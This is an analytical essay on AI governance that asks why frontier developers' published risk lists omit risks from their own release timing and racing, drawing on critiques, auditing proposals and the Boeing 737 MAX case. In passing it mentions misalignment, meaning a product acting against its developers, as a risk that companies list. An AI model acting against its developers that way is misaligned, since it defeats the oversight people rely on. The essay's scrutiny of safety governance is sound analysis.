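Zvi Mowshowitz has examined the lists in most detail. His *On Google's Safety Plan* calls Google DeepMind's four risk areas "kind of a taxonomy of fault". Misuse is the user's fault, misalignment and mistakes are the model's fault (deliberate in the first case, accidental in the second), and structural risks are nobody's fault. None of the four areas blames the developer, though Zvi does not make that point. He objects that fault is a poor guide to causes, and that the areas seem to omit cases where a person slowly loses control of their own life by deferring to an AI system. He also praises Google for publishing the plan and defends its scope, since "Google doesn't get to Do Governance".

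Zvi was harsher about OpenAI's framework of April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he complains that the framework leaves out persuasion, mistakes, dangers from several AI systems interacting, and dangers nobody has thought of yet. He also worries that OpenAI "is not tying its hands" against future pressure to release, and points out that the company had recently launched models after very short testing. He treats that pressure as a reason to distrust the safeguards, but doesn't ask OpenAI to list it as a risk.

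### The argument in steps

The critics' complaints can be assembled into an argument about the lists:

1. Whoever writes a risk list chooses which causes go on it.
2. Causes such as criminals and faulty models call for safeguards that the company can sell, or at least control.
3. Causes such as a hurried launch call for delay, or for limits that outsiders set.
4. A company that writes its own list therefore protects its business by leaving its own decisions off.

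AI developers largely decide which risks go on their own lists. OpenAI's 2023 list included persuasion, with a "critical" level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, but OpenAI removed the category in 2025. Wording also matters. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework as describing one danger as the "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". A developer that used such a model for its own research would also accelerate progress, but the word "misuse" directs attention to others. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind chose the word for that reason.

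Companies also write such lists for others. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that US Defense Department contracts had AI companies forecast risks that their own products might pose. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the underlying claim that these companies are especially good at such forecasting was dubious and had dangerous implications. But companies don't fully control what they assess, because the EU code names four risks that every signatory has to cover.

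Zvi writes that every precaution in OpenAI's framework is "good business sense" and that he can find none that hurts its business. If OpenAI had something close to a superhuman AI researcher, he writes, it would keep the system away from competitors for ordinary commercial reasons. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, likewise say that alignment work matters "from both a commercial and a safety lens", since customers want a model that does what they ask.

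Still, some safeguards cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly needs about 20% more computing, and a strict filter turns away honest customers. The argument holds as long as these costs are smaller than the cost of waiting. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month for a year, until a rival overtakes it. A filter that costs 5% of revenue would cost $600 million over that year. A two-month delay would cost $2 billion, because the rival would still overtake the model on the same date.

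The third step is too simple, because a company can deal with a hurried launch without delaying it, by starting its tests earlier or hiring more testers. In the invented case of the coding model, a second team of testers might have found the flaw by late April. Listing release timing as a risk source would then have cost the company only some extra salaries, which is a weak reason to hide it. Listing the effect of a launch on rivals is more awkward for the company, since hiring testers would not reduce that effect.

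Anyone who concludes that the omission serves the companies' interests also has to explain why the companies list misalignment. A list designed only to protect the business would surely leave out the risk that the product acts against its developers, and most frameworks say the company will stop development under some conditions. Some people reply that such warnings are advertising. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, calls this theory "galaxy brained marketing" while commending Google DeepMind for being honest about misalignment. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the answer. AI Now similarly argues that warnings about existential risk help the industry by making flawed systems look all-powerful.

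If naming a danger is marketing and leaving one out is concealment, though, no list could count in a company's favour. Outsiders can check one prediction of the marketing theory, which is that companies should advertise frightening abilities most eagerly to investors, who decide what the company is worth. In the survey of the 100 largest companies, only two acknowledged misalignment in documents written for investors, customers and the public, and four acknowledged dangerous capabilities. These low counts are evidence against the marketing theory, although OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample.

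### How the same list could arise without anyone intending it

A safety team could also leave these decisions off its list in good faith, by writing down only the problems it is allowed to fix. Tegmark himself describes the companies this way when he tells Axios that all of them "succumb to the incentives".

According to Robert Wiblin's summary of his interview with Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper, the hard part of the team's work is now to "land the obvious useful thing inside a complicated organisation" rather than to find the ideal approach, and each safety feature in Google's Gemini models has to fit hundreds of constraints that affect each other. In the transcript, *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. People with that job have good reason to concentrate on problems for which they can get something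 built, and the launch date is unlikely to be one of those problems.

A reader who commented on the paper when it came out thought that safety at Google DeepMind depended less on the quality of the team's plans than on whether leaders would make moderate sacrifices for safety, and later said the same of Anthropic. Another reader suggested that the team look for ideas that improve both safety and capability, because a company is much more likely to use them. That advice is sensible for any one proposal, but if everyone follows it, nobody will propose measures that require sacrifices from the company.

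Suppose a team starts with 20 risk sources, of which 15 need a technical fix and 5 need a delay. No manager objects to naming the sources that need a delay, but managers approve work on only 10% of them, compared with 80% of those that need a technical fix. If the team lists only the sources it has approval to work on, its list will have, on average, 12 that need a technical fix and 0.5 that need a delay. The share that need a delay falls from 25% to 4%.

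General criteria can also exclude racing from a company's list of risks without anyone deciding to leave it out. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, as Zvi summarises it, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Acceleration risk, which OpenAI had listed for GPT-4 two years earlier, would not easily meet these criteria, because it builds up gradually and OpenAI could only measure it by asking forecasters.

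Even in this weaker version, self-interest affects which omissions the leaders notice. They will probably correct a list that leaves out a threat to the company, but not one that leaves out a threat the company poses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compared company policies with four categories of risk. The policies fully covered only information security, which includes theft of the company's own models. They partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. This is consistent with self-interest, but the EU code and the American state laws also fully cover information security, so it may just be the easiest category to write rules for.

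A harsher view is that the contents of the list hardly matter. In a discussion of Zvi's post about Google on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suspected that a company would ignore or amend any safety plan that interfered with building more capable models, and called such plans "nice-sounding non-binding PR". The commenter distinguished the company from the document's writers, who might be sincere. But if companies thought the lists were worthless, they would lose little by adding an entry on racing.

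Staff at these companies do talk about the subject elsewhere. Axios quoted someone at Anthropic who thought the company meant well but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system aligned. A company determined to hide such worries would presumably not let its employees voice them publicly. It seems more plausible that employees are free to discuss problems they have no authority to solve, and that the official list covers the problems they can solve.

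### Lists by people with no model to sell

If commercial interest explained the omission, people outside the companies should list the risks that the companies leave out, and some do. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside gave the AI race its own heading in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, analyses arms races alongside accidents, misuse and misalignment, although both authors reject the usual idea of superintelligence.

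*Frontier AI Auditing* is the best evidence against the view that the omission serves the companies' interests. It proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies as accountants examine their books, and none of its authors lists a frontier developer as an employer. Yet its four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harmful social effects. The paper states that structural risks "are not a design target", though its authors would not object to auditing them. Its examples of structural risks have little to do with racing: people losing skills they have handed over to AI, changes across the whole economy, and greater dependence on electricity.

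So a short list is not by itself evidence that a company knows it is at fault. But Brundage and colleagues choose their risk categories by a different rule from Google DeepMind's. They want auditors to focus on risks where "an AI company's action or inaction can be directly linked to harmful outcomes". The hypothetical coding model's April launch would qualify, since the company chose the date.

Their proposal also deals with such decisions outside the list of risks. Auditors would examine how a company decides what to develop and release, whether it habitually cuts corners, and what incentives the people who wrote its documents had. At the second of the four levels of scrutiny, auditors would read release checklists and records of decisions and interview staff from several departments. They could discover that the company had moved the coding model's launch to April because of a rival. That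 would be a real division of labour, with a short list of harms and a separate inspection of the decisions behind them. The auditors might still miss the effect of the move on the rival's own testing.

Brundage and colleagues tested their categories against 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the categories covered every incident that involved a frontier system and did serious harm. This is reassuring about types of harm, but the test can't show whether the categories leave out a cause. The hospital attack would have counted as misuse, and so as covered, whatever the reason for the launch date.

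Outsiders are not completely independent either. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for outside evaluators such as METR, acknowledge that these evaluators rely on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Evaluators may have good reasons for leaving structural risks out, but they would also find it awkward to tell a company that it should not be racing.

### Legal and antitrust reasons for silence

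A company's lawyers might want the launch date left off the list of risks even if nobody else at the company objected to including it. In a negligence case, it matters whether the company could have foreseen the harm. If the coding model's developer had written in April that a hurried launch could let a dangerous flaw through, the hospital's lawyers would quote that sentence as evidence that the developer knew of the risk.

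Leaving these decisions out of a risk list protects a company less than it seems to, because a court might order the company to hand over its emails, which probably include a complaint from a tester. A written assessment can also help the company's defence by showing that it considered the danger and took reasonable steps. A cautious lawyer may still prefer to leave the decisions out, since the public sees a risk list long before any court sees the emails.

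The first company to list its own racing would also look worse than competitors that race just as hard and don't mention it, if observers judge AI companies against each other. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, argues that Anthropic benefits because observers are "grading on a curve". A rule requiring every company to list its racing would remove the disadvantage of going first, much as compulsory reporting did for emissions.

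Antitrust law is a less convincing excuse. It forbids competitors to agree to hold back products, so companies have to be careful about promising to delay if others do. But a company doesn't need an agreement to write that its own launch may make rivals hurry. Developers have also publicly said things that are closer to what the law forbids. In its policy, Anthropic offers to delay in order to match careful competitors, and Amodei and Altman have both called for the industry to slow down. Fear of antitrust law did not prevent those statements, so it probably did not keep this admission off a risk list.

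Some people also think competition makes AI safer, so they might leave it off a list of risks in good conscience. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, reviews ways that AI could lead to very bad outcomes. Its author is especially worried about power ending up with AI or a few unelected people, and is therefore wary of measures that "reduce the level of competition among AI model providers". Competition can limit each company's power while also giving all of them a reason to cut their testing short, so a list could include both concentrated power and competition as dangers.

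### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues say the crashes show the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work, in a case where "commercial pressures overrode safety concerns". Aviation already had compulsory incident reports, advance approval of designs and long experience of hazard analysis, all of which are less developed for AI.

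The Boeing case supports part of the critics' argument, that commercial pressure can turn a design problem into a catastrophe and that a company under pressure is a poor judge of how well it is resisting. It is much weaker evidence about why a company would leave that pressure off a list of risks. An engineer who analyses the hazards of a flight control system asks what happens if a sensor fails or the tail moves when it shouldn't. That analysis wouldn't normally cover competition from Airbus. If Boeing's engineers left it out, they may simply have been doing their job, as the safety researchers at Google DeepMind say they are.

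Boeing needed someone other than the managers who set the schedule to examine the competitive pressure, with the power to act on what they found. Brundage and colleagues draw similar lessons, arguing that auditors should look at whole systems as well as components and that people who report problems need independence and protection from retaliation. Listing competition in Boeing's hazard analysis would have achieved little if the same managers had reviewed it.

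The comparison is also incomplete. The 737 MAX endangered people aboard or beneath Boeing's own aircraft, while an AI company that hurries can also increase the danger from its rivals' products.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in what they predict about places other than the published list.

| Explanation | Governance documents | Confidential reports to a regulator | Early drafts of the risk list |
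|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate self-interest | Vague about release decisions | Also vague, since the regulator could impose limits | Racing appears, and managers remove it |
| Teams list what they may fix | Nothing, because nobody has the job | An answer if the regulator asks | Racing never appears |
| Division of labour | Specific, with someone in charge | Specific | Racing never appears, or the team refers it to someone else |
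| Legal caution | Vague | Franker | Racing appears, and lawyers remove it |

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks, it explained how the problem would be handled elsewhere. It said that many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", much the same reason Google DeepMind gave for setting structural risks aside. It also described its own measures, including a ban on using its products for political manipulation and support for state laws on labelling AI content. Zvi was unpersuaded, because he thought a society could hardly prepare for a model that can convince almost anyone of anything. But readers could at least see who was now responsible for the problem. If the division-of-labour explanation is right, companies should be able to give a similar account of their launch dates.

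A self-interested company should be more willing to discuss racing when it is ahead, because a slowdown would then preserve its lead. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown fit this fairly well. They came from Amodei and Altman, whose companies were ahead, while Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, implied that no slowdown was needed. But the leading companies also had the most alarming models, so they may have been the first to see the danger. Whether a company keeps warning about its own pace after it falls behind would be stronger evidence.

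Confidential reports could help show whether companies omit these decisions out of legal caution or to avoid limits on them. Under the EU code, signatories already have to tell the AI Office how they decided to release a model. If those reports discuss rivals' launches candidly and the public summaries do not, fear of lawsuits or bad publicity is the more likely explanation. If the reports are equally vague, the company may not want the regulator to know, or the regulator's question may have been too imprecise, which the AI Office could check by asking a more precise one.

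Drafts of the risk lists would be the best evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-interest and a division of labour seem equally likely explanations at first. Vague governance documents might have an 80% chance of appearing under self-interest. They might still have a 30% chance under a division of labour, because the field is young and companies write little down. Finding such documents would raise the probability of self-interest from 50% to about 73%. Somebody might then find a draft from which a manager deleted an entry on racing. If that had a 40% chance under self-interest and a 2% chance under a division of labour, the probability of self-interest would rise from 73% to about 98%.

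Outsiders have never been able to look for such a draft, but the evaluators OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit might be able to. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to learn how a company produces its documents. The evaluators could ask the people who wrote a risk list what they left out and who told them to, although the company could probably withhold any advice from its lawyers.
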